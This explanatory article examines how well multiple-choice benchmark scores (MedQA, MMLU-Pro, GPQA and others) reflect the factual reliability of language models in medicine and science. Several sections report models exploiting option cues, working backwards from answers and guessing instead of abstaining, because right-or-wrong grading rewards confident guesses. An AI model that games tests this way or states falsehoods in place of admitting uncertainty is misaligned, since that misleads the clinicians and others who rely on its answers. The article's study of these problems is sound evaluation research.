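# Multiple-Choice Accuracy as a Measure of Factual Reliability in Science and Medicine

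## What a multiple-choice score records and what it is taken to show

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually report how their models do on multiple-choice exams in science and medicine. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picked the right option. Companies, journalists and researchers often treat it as a measure of how reliable a model is on scientific or medical facts. But people who ask a chatbot about a drug interaction or a chemical reaction type a question without listing possible answers, and they read a written reply. Researchers have therefore begun to test how well exam scores reflect accuracy in ordinary use by removing the options, altering them, or checking written answers claim by claim.

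### One item from stem to score

Here is an invented item of the kind these exams contain:

> A 71-year-old man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for atrial fibrillation. Six days after he starts an antibiotic for a urinary infection, his INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, has risen from 2.4 to 6.1. Which antibiotic is the most likely cause?
>
> A. Nitrofurantoin
> B. Fosfomycin
> C. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
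> D. Cefalexin

The text down to the question mark is the *stem*. Option C is the *key*, the answer listed as correct, because this drug slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin. Options A, B and D, which have little effect on warfarin, are the *distractors*.

A testing program sends the model the stem, the options and an instruction on how to reply. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. In October 2026 they gave 28 model configurations all 1,273 test questions from MedQA, a medical question set. Each request contained the stem, the four options in their original order and an instruction, with no earlier conversation, and the models had no web search or tools. The text-generating models had to return one field containing one letter from A to D.

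If the model returns C, the program compares it with the stored key and records a 1. It records a 0 for a wrong answer such as B, a refusal, or a reply that breaks off or that the program cannot read. Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten further attempts after a failed reply before counting the question as wrong. The model's *multiple-choice accuracy* is the number of ones divided by the number of questions. The best model in that test had 1,233 ones out of 1,273, or 96.86%.

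Other researchers let the model reason in writing before it answers, so the scoring program has to find the answer letter in the text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) score the exam set MMLU-Pro with a script that looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if that fails, and picks an option at random if both fail. If the script can't find a letter in a reply to a ten-option question, the reply still has about a one-in-ten chance of earning a point, whereas Freyer and colleagues would give it none.

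A multiple-choice score depends only on which letter the model chooses. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out that a model may have reasoned through the case, recognised the answer among the options, or remembered the question from its training data. They note that these routes all produce the same score but imply very different clinical ability. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, writes on a personal blog that a model can also reach the right letter by flawed reasoning.

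The score also measures agreement with the answer key, which is not quite the same as being right. Experts who checked the MMLU-Pro questions for Wang and colleagues found 350 wrong keys among the questions taken from an older exam set. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of their 1,273 MedQA questions because the stem may refer to a picture that the text version lacks, but kept them in the main score.

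### The same question without options

If the models receive the stem without the four options, one might answer "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", another "co-trimoxazole" and another "Bactrim". These are names for the same drug, but a script that looks for a letter can't score any of them. Another model might answer "ciprofloxacin", which doctors also use for urinary infections and which can also raise the INR of a patient on warfarin. The options had ruled out ciprofloxacin and left only one "most likely" answer, but now an examiner has to decide whether to accept it. A model might also abstain, replying that it cannot tell without the patient's list of medicines, or name the right drug and then give bad advice about the next dose of warfarin.

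An *open answer* is text that the model writes without seeing any options. A person or, as in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, a second model has to read it.

Some stems don't make clear what kind of answer is wanted unless the options are shown. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes a question about a man with a wasted forearm, a stiff leg and frequent falls. It asks what is "most likely associated with the cause" of his symptoms, and the options include two immune-system gene variants, a viral infection and a mutation in the gene SOD1. The textbook evidence quoted in the paper points to SOD1 through its link to the nerve disease ALS. A physician who saw only the stem and answered "ALS" would have understood the case but not given the answer marked as correct.

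### The main question sets

Six sets supply most of the scores at issue.

| Set | What an item asks | Where the items come from | Options | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | Mostly a patient's case, then the diagnosis, treatment or mechanism | US medical licensing exam, real and mock | 4 (5 in one version) | 1,273 in the test |
| MedMCQA | A short question, often a single fact, from one of 21 subjects | Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, and mock tests | 4 | 193,155 in all |
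| PubMedQA | What a study's results imply for the question in its title | Abstracts of biomedical articles | yes, no, maybe | 500 in the test |
| MedBullets | A patient's case, then the diagnosis or next step | An online study platform for the US exam | 4 or 5 | 308 |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level problems in 14 subjects, from physics to law | An older exam set, a science website, college exams | up to 10 | 12,032 |
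| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry | Experts in those fields | 4 | 198 |

MedQA is the test that medical developers cite most. Jin and colleagues gathered its questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, but English-language tests, including the recent medical suite *Medmarks* (2026), mostly use the US part. Jin's team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question to stay within fair-use law, so some questions lack their most tempting wrong option. The team meant the exam to be open-book, with a program searching 18 textbooks for evidence, but Freyer and colleagues gave their models no books. Two physicians judged that the textbooks held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions.

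*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a much larger question set than MedQA, with much shorter questions. Its stems average about 13 words, compared with roughly 117 for MedQA. The answers to its official test set are not public, so Nananukul and Kejriwal, for instance, used 1,000 questions from the public validation set.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading more than memory. Its questions are the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce a heart-rhythm disorder. The model gets the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. The answer key follows the article's conclusion, so a correct "yes" about statins means that the model interpreted one study as its authors did, not that statins really help. A program that always answered "yes" would score 55.2%, and a person who worked without the conclusions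 scored 78.0%.

Two question sets based on the same medical licensing exam can give one model quite different scores. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) built MedBullets from questions that the study platform of the same name had posted publicly between April 2022 and December 2023. The set imitates the later stages of the exam that MedQA draws on. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version of MedBullets and 78.6% on MedQA. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 still scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points.

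The questions in the two science sets were selected for difficulty. Wang and colleagues started from MMLU, an exam set in 57 subjects on which leading models had clustered at 86 to 87%. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, added harder problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong answer choices. GPQA began as 448 questions written by domain experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of them right after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access, while experts in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

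### Why the format became standard

Developers use multiple-choice tests mainly because they cost little to score. Qiao Jin notes that a fixed list of possible answers lets a developer measure accuracy without hiring clinical experts. Freyer and colleagues collected 68,742 outcomes, counting repeat runs. A physician who spent two minutes grading each one would need about 2,300 hours, while a script can compare the chosen letters with the answer key in almost no time.

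The grading is also objective, in the narrow sense that two graders with the same answer sheet cannot disagree about whether C equals C. And anyone can repeat it years later on the same questions, or set it beside other people's results. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, could pool 207 results from 41 biomedical studies because every study reported the same fraction, correct answers over questions asked. The pooled figure rose from 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 90% for OpenAI's versions from GPT-4o to o1, which date from 2024. (The 96.86% above, on a different mix of questions, comes from models of 2026.)

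Exams written for people also come with a human standard for comparison, such as the pass mark of about 60% on the US licensing exam. Jin would make modest use of that mark, excluding models that score below it from any clinical evaluation. Jin also calls the multiple-choice format unrealistic because real life doesn't provide a list of answers to choose from.

### Three claims in the word "proxy"

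Many readers of these scores want to know a system's *factual reliability*, which is how often its statements are true, including how rarely it states something false when it lacks the correct answer. An exam score measures only part of this. A page of advice on warfarin may contain twenty statements, of which the name of the antibiotic is one. A model that declines to answer avoids making a false statement, but Freyer and colleagues score a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

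Examiners have long experience of what a good mark implies about a human candidate. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) examined whether a model's mark can be read the same way, using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best of twelve configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 scored 94.8%. If models were just stronger versions of human candidates, they should tend to miss the questions that people find hard. Question difficulty for people and for models correlated only moderately, at 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. A simulation in which models differed from people only by a uniform advantage gave 0.63. García-Hidalgo warns against reading a model's mark as equivalent evidence of human competence, though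 the study did not measure clinical performance.

People who accept the score anyway use it as a proxy for something harder to measure. Calling it a proxy can mean three different things, which are easiest to tell apart by comparing the score with open answers to the same questions.

The claim about *level* is that a model that scores, say, 90% on the exam also gets about 90% right when it writes the answers itself. A hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect in a thousand replies relies on this claim. The claim about *items* is that a model can answer a particular question unaided if it picked the correct option on the exam, and cannot if it didn't. A developer who uses exam results to find the topics a model has not mastered relies on this one. The claim about *ranking* is only that the model with the higher exam score is also more accurate in open answers. This may be enough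 for a buyer choosing between two products.

Suppose that five invented models answer the same 100 questions, once with options and once without.

| Model | Right with options | Right without options | Questions where the two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Q | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| R | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| S | 91 | 88 | 3 |
| T | 90 | 89 | 1 |

The exam measures model P's overall accuracy exactly but gives the wrong result on 40 individual questions. P answered 20 of them correctly only with the options in view and the other 20 only without them, which can happen when a model picks a distractor over the answer it would have written unprompted. The exam ranks Q and R in the right order but overstates the accuracy of both by 30 points. For S and T, it gives the right result on nearly every question and is off by at most three points on overall accuracy, but it still ranks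 them in the wrong order because the gap between them is smaller than the measurement errors. Close scores are common among leading models; García-Hidalgo found the strongest configurations clustered near the ceiling.

The claims are not fully independent. If every verdict on every question carried over for every model, the level and the ranking would too. Otherwise, a study that supports one claim may not establish the others.

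### Scores in late 2026

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, the best program got 36.7% of the US questions right. By autumn 2026, Freyer and colleagues' best configuration had scored 96.86%, and Nananukul and Kejriwal's had scored 94.7%. In September, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), a model named Darwin became the first to score 100%.

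Darwin comes from OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search engine and chatbot for doctors. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, only institutional partners and researchers can use Darwin, but US clinicians can use the three other models the company unveiled with it for free. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reported that 1.12 million verified US clinicians were using the company's service by September, and that in August they were on course to send it more than 40 million queries in thirty days. A doctor asking about a patient whose INR has jumped to 6.1 types something like the stem of a multiple-choice question but has no answer options to include.

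## How guessing and partial knowledge raise a score

A test-taker who knows nothing about antibiotics still has a one-in-four chance of choosing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in the warfarin question. A multiple-choice score can therefore include points for answers the model did not know. How many points it gains this way depends on the number of options and how many the model can rule out.

### The simple guessing model

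Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With m options, a blind guess is right 1/m of the time, so the expected score S is

> S = K + (1 − K)/m

Collecting the terms in K gives S − 1/m = K(1 − 1/m), and therefore

> K = (S − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model that can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 will get about 10 of those right and score about 70%. With ten options, it would guess about 4 right and score about 64%. The classical correction for guessing works backward from the score. A score of 70% implies that the model could answer 60% of the questions without guessing if there were four options, and 66.7% if there were ten.

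| Share of answers known | Expected score, four options | Expected score, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 91% |

These figures are averages, and results on a single exam vary. Someone who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions will get between 5 and 15 right about 19 times in 20.

The correction lowers low scores the most. It reduces the 36.7% that the best program scored on MedQA in 2020 to 15.6%, and the 34% that skilled non-experts scored on GPQA to 12%. High scores change little. The best configuration that Freyer and colleagues tested in 2026 missed 40 of 1,273 questions. If it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it didn't know about 53 answers and guessed 13 of them correctly, so its score falls from 96.86% to 95.8%. Blind guessing is therefore a minor problem for the scores of today's leading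 models, but it isn't the only problem with multiple-choice scores.

### Ruling out some of the options

Knowledge is rarely all or nothing, however. A model may have learned that nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin barely affect warfarin without knowing which of the other two drugs does. It then has an even chance of picking the key. In general, a model that can rule out j distractors and guesses among the rest is right with probability 1/(m − j). If u₀ is the share of questions on which it can rule out nothing, u₁ the share on which it can rule out one distractor, and so on, the expected score becomes

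> S = K + u₀/m + u₁/(m − 1) + u₂/(m − 2) + …

A model that knows half the answers on a four-option exam and narrows each remaining question to two options will score 75% on average. The correction for guessing assumes that its guesses succeed only a quarter of the time, so the corrected score is 66.7%, although the model knows only 50% of the answers. Adding options does not necessarily solve this. A model that can rule out six distractors on a ten-option question still has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The extra wrong answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro therefore make guessing harder only if models find them plausible. Options can also contain cues that help a model with no knowledge of the subject.

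Correcting a score for guessing can lower it too much. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of exam scoring methods, describes long-standing criticism of a correction first published in 1920 for true-false questions. Critics object that it assumes test-takers either know the answer or guess blindly, and that it treats every wrong answer as a failed guess. A model that has learned something false about cefalexin will pick cefalexin every time, and the correction will subtract points for a lucky guess elsewhere that the model never made.

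Two models can get the same score even if one knows much more than the other. For example, a hypothetical model might know the answers to 80 of 100 questions and hold false beliefs about the other 20. Another might know 60, narrow each of the remaining 40 to two options, and get 20 of those right. Both would score 80%, and the correction for guessing would give both 73.3%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. An examiner would need more than the models' chosen answers to tell them apart.

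Asking a model which options are wrong is one way to measure its partial knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied several scoring schemes from education research to 31 models. In elimination scoring, the model's task is to list every wrong option. Its score is the proportion of wrong options it lists, or zero if it lists the correct answer. This scheme ranked the models differently from plain accuracy, and the difference was larger than rewording the ordinary instructions could explain. The Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options, so a low elimination score may reflect caution as well as ignorance.

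### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners more often respond to guessing with *negative marking*. A correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses points, traditionally 1/(m − 1) for a question with m options. That is a third of a point with four options and a ninth with ten. Out of every m blind guesses, on average one gains a point and the other m − 1 lose 1/(m − 1) each, so the gains and losses cancel. For someone who answers every question, the resulting percentage equals the corrected K above.

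*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, gives two reasons for penalising wrong answers. Penalties remove random noise from marks, and they encourage students to recognise what they don't know, a desirable habit in a doctor. When wrong answers aren't penalised, students answer nearly every question.

The penalty can also be set to demand more confidence. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Then

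> expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
>
> = (p − t)/(1 − t)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns zero and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a student with probability p of being right gains on average by answering exactly when p is greater than t. For a question with m options, setting t = 1/m gives a penalty of (1/m)/(1 − 1/m) = 1/(m − 1), so the traditional rule is the case in which the required confidence equals the success rate of a blind guess. This threshold is very low. A student who can rule out just one of four options has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. To make students leave a question blank unless they are 75% sure, an examiner has to deduct 3 points for an error, and to require 90% confidence, 9 points.

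### Five models on a medical school's exams

In early 2025, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues gave five models the final exams of four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain (*When AI models take the exam*, 2025). The models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions were in Spanish and had four options each. The exams deducted 0.25 points for a wrong answer in infectious diseases and respiratory medicine, and 0.33 in neurology and cardiovascular medicine. The prompt included the penalty and instructions to omit an answer if unsure and to maximise the final score.

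Every model answered every question, in two separate runs. Their average mark was 8.75 out of 10, against 5.76 for the students.

The penalties for wrong answers were too small to show whether the models could tell when they were unsure. A penalty of 0.25 cancels the average gain from blind guessing on five-option questions, but these questions had four options. A blind guess therefore gained 0.0625 points on average in two of the courses and 0.0025 in the others, so guessing raised the expected score even without any knowledge of the answer. The instruction to omit uncertain answers conflicted with the instruction to maximise the score, and the models' behaviour fits the second one.

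The penalties also did not change how the models ranked within an exam. If every model answers every question, a penalty of r per wrong answer turns an accuracy of a into (1 + r)a − r, which lowers the marks but keeps them in the same order. GPT-4o's 7.46 in respiratory medicine, for instance, corresponds to about 80% correct answers.

Newer models behave similarly. *Check The Scoreboard* used the traditional 1/(m − 1) penalty and allowed abstention. OpenAI's GPT-5 models rarely abstained, and the ranking of all the models stayed close to the ranking by accuracy. The older Command-R+ abstained often, which may have lowered its score, because under that penalty a blind guess has no effect on the score on average and a guess based on any partial knowledge raises it.

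### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. If an abstention scores 0, the same as an error, then any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for guessing.

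Imagine two models that both know 80 of 100 four-option answers. One abstains on the other 20, scores 80% and makes no false statements. The other guesses, scores about 85% and makes about 15 false statements. A leaderboard puts the guesser first, though the model that abstains has the better factual reliability. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, they found only one, a test based on real user chats, that gave any credit for admitting ignorance. (Some research question sets do offer such a choice, such as the "insufficient information" option in LitQA2.)

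"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks. Each prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the version published in *Nature* the next year.

That version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 short factual questions that have no answer options. The team tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each error. The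 other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that reduced false answers in all four models.

This is good evidence about what accuracy rewards, but weaker evidence that accuracy scores made today's models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. OpenAI, where most of the Kalai paper's authors worked, states on its web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives.

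*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument, claiming that a language model only computes the next piece of text and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. Incentives could then change the style of what it generates, but it would still have to generate something. This seems too strong, because "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more likely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

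### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Models may be unable to use the proposed threshold even when they are given it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an equivalent scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested this in medicine by giving eleven models the 1,273 MedQA questions with a fifth option, "I don't know", and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained. Answering everything was a poor policy here, unlike in the Spanish exams. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. Even a model with the 96.86% accuracy that Freyer and colleagues recorded a year later would lose about 2.2 points per question by always answering.

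The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than a program that abstains on every question. Models can also abstain too often. In one test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%.

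*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording in tests of 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never reduce abstention. The models responded to the mention of abstaining but barely to the penalty for an error. Larger open models, up to 32 billion parameters, did little better, though the *Nature* results suggest that leading models respond more.

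Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But the conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at the 75% threshold, the system scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

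## How the answer options reveal the right answer

Options can also supply information that a model lacks. Suppose a model sees only the stem of the warfarin question. It gives ciprofloxacin a 40% chance of being the cause, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole 30%, and nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin and cefalexin 2% each. If it had to write an answer, it would write "ciprofloxacin" and be wrong. But ciprofloxacin isn't one of the four options on the exam, so the same model picks the correct answer, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

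Picking an answer from a list is a different and usually easier task than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference formally. A question has a set of correct answers, often with many possible wordings, and a model answering without options has to produce one of them. A model that sees the options only has to distinguish one correct answer from a few wrong ones. On one MMLU-Pro question in the paper, DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option when it saw the list but wrote a wrong answer when it didn't.

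A model with some knowledge of the subject may recognise the key or rule out distractors. It may also use an *option cue*, a feature of the options that helps it pick the key without the knowledge the question is meant to test.

### The cueing effect in medical students

Medical educators have studied this problem in people for decades and call it the *cueing effect*. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) measured it in 375 medical students in Leiden in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*. Each student took two versions of a practice exam in random order, one with answer options and one in which they wrote answers of one to four words.

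*Positive cueing* occurs when a student writes a wrong answer but picks the right option, and *negative cueing* when a student writes the right answer but picks a wrong option. Among students who took the written version first, the typical student showed positive cueing on about 20% of questions and negative cueing on about 4%. The options therefore helped far more often than they misled, though on one question 38.5% of a group wrote the right answer and then picked a wrong option.

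Average scores were 14 points higher with options in one course and 18 points higher in the other. Some of this difference came from lucky guesses, which the researchers could not separate from cueing. In the second course, where each question had four options, students who wrote their answers first scored 51.6% and students with options scored 70.0%. Blind guessing on every question they didn't know would have raised the first score to about 63.7%, so guessing could explain about two-thirds of the difference.

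The options also gave students answers they could use later. In the first course, students who had already seen the multiple-choice version scored 72.3% on the written version, compared with 57.0% for those who hadn't.

Careful editing may reduce the effect. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) used professionally edited questions from the US licensing exam. For each of 71 questions, they randomly gave students a version with options or one without, never both. The questions were still generally harder without options, but they separated strong students from weak ones about equally well either way. The researchers concluded that the two formats were interchangeable. That conclusion is about people, whose reading habits and memory differ from a model's.

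### Length, wording and the odd one out

*Test-wise* students can find the correct answer without knowing the subject, often by using the question writer's mistakes. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, gives the example of a question about a drowsy, dehydrated 20-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting. Students must choose what a blood test would show: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium or metabolic alkalosis. Every patient's blood sugar is low, high or normal, so if only one option is correct, a test-wise student can rule out the last two without knowing any medicine. This raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in three.

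The guide also notes that writers pay more attention to the correct answer than to the distractors, so grammatical errors tend to appear in the distractors. The correct answer is also often the longest option, since a writer may add qualifications to make it strictly true.

Models respond to cues in the length and wording of answer options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, took 306 medical image questions in which the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the wrong options. They had GPT-5.4 edit the options to reduce the difference while keeping the question, the image and the correct answer the same. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points across 17 model configurations. In another 101 questions, it fell by 3.50 points when the edits removed conspicuous wording such as "always" and "never" from the wrong options.

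After the length edits, models picked the edited distractors 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often. This suggests that accuracy fell partly because the models had been avoiding the shorter distractors for how they looked, and not just because the new options were harder to read. The edits may also have made the distractors more medically plausible, so length may not explain the full 6.58-point fall in accuracy.

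An option can also stand out because of its subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a school science question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the outlier and got the question wrong.

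### Working backwards and inferring the question

On a calculation question, a model can test each option instead of solving the problem. For example, a question might ask for the whole number x for which x³ + x = 130 and offer 3, 4, 5 and 6. Someone who can't solve a cubic equation can still try each option, get 30, 68, 130 and 222, and choose 5. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites earlier observations of models using this "plug-and-chug" tactic.

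A model may even be able to reconstruct a question it hasn't seen. Researchers study this with a *choices-only test*, which gives the model the options but not the stem. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave such tests to four open models on three question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter.

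The team tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They showed the stem but printed the correct answer under all four letters, so only a model that remembered the right letter could score above the baseline, and the models almost never scored above it. The models' results when shown one option at a time also did not explain their success on two of the three sets, so they were probably comparing the options with each other.

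The team told Llama 2 to guess the missing question and then answer it. On the school science set ARC, the model picked the correct answer in 43 cases where it had also invented a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the real one.

Newer models seem to be better at guessing the missing question from the options. In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that three models wrote during choices-only tests. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these texts passed three standard checks.

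Balepur and colleagues consider this strategy less of a problem than picking the odd one out, because the model has to know something about the subject to infer a question and answer it. That is a fair reason to treat the exam as a test of knowledge, but it gives less support for using the score to predict accuracy in ordinary use, because a doctor who types a question into a chatbot doesn't supply four options to help the model work out what the answer might be.

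### What a small model can learn from the options alone

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options reveal about the correct answer by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick it without seeing the question. They trained the model on each question set's own training questions where these existed. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

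The last column of this table shows the results corrected for guessing. It gives the model's improvement over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

| Question set | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
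| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

TruthfulQA's developers had reduced its options from four to two because people had found that the odd one out was often correct. The trained model still found other differences between true and false options. A repaired version of the commonsense test HellaSwag excluded questions that models could answer without the stem, but the trained model scored 93% on it, up from 87% on the original.

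These results show that the right and wrong options differ in detectable ways, but a model taking the exam normally might not notice the differences. The small model had thousands of examples to learn the habits of each set's writers. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

A choices-only score can also include correct answers that a model reached by inferring the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these answers from true shortcuts. They gave only the options from 12 question sets to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and took a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, the vote was right for 83% of the questions, which happens to match the figure for Chandak's trained model. But after they set aside questions that the models had correctly inferred, only 6% still counted as having a shortcut. This count depends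 on a model's judgment of whether two questions mean the same thing, and GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of these judgments.

### Distractors written by language models

Language models can easily write extra distractors, which should make guessing harder. But if a person wrote the key, it may stand out by its style. Balepur and colleagues suggested this in 2024 as a reason choices-only accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different language models write similar distractors, which generally don't resemble those written by people. A model could therefore learn to recognise machine-written options even if another model wrote them.

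The trained model's results fit this explanation. It closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra distractors, but only 19% on the original MMLU. When a language model wrote a whole replica of MMLU from source documents, the trained model scored 61% from the options alone.

Raman and colleagues found a different pattern in models without such training. After they adjusted for the number of options, almost all models without built-in reasoning gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The two findings are compatible, because machine-written distractors may leave a stylistic trace that models can use only after practice. The trace would then matter most for models trained on similar machine-written questions.

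Poor distractors can also make scores too low. The *BenchMarker* audit estimated that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, while the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the machine-written distractors is "does not change", so a model that knows the physics has to guess between them.

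### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested how models score on a medical exam when they have no real knowledge to draw on. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used it to write four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Together, they wrote 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

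The questions were about an organ that doesn't exist, and the tested models, which dated from 2024 or earlier, had not seen the textbooks. The models still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, about what blind guessing would give. Under the standard correction for guessing, the models' average would imply that they knew 52% of the answers.

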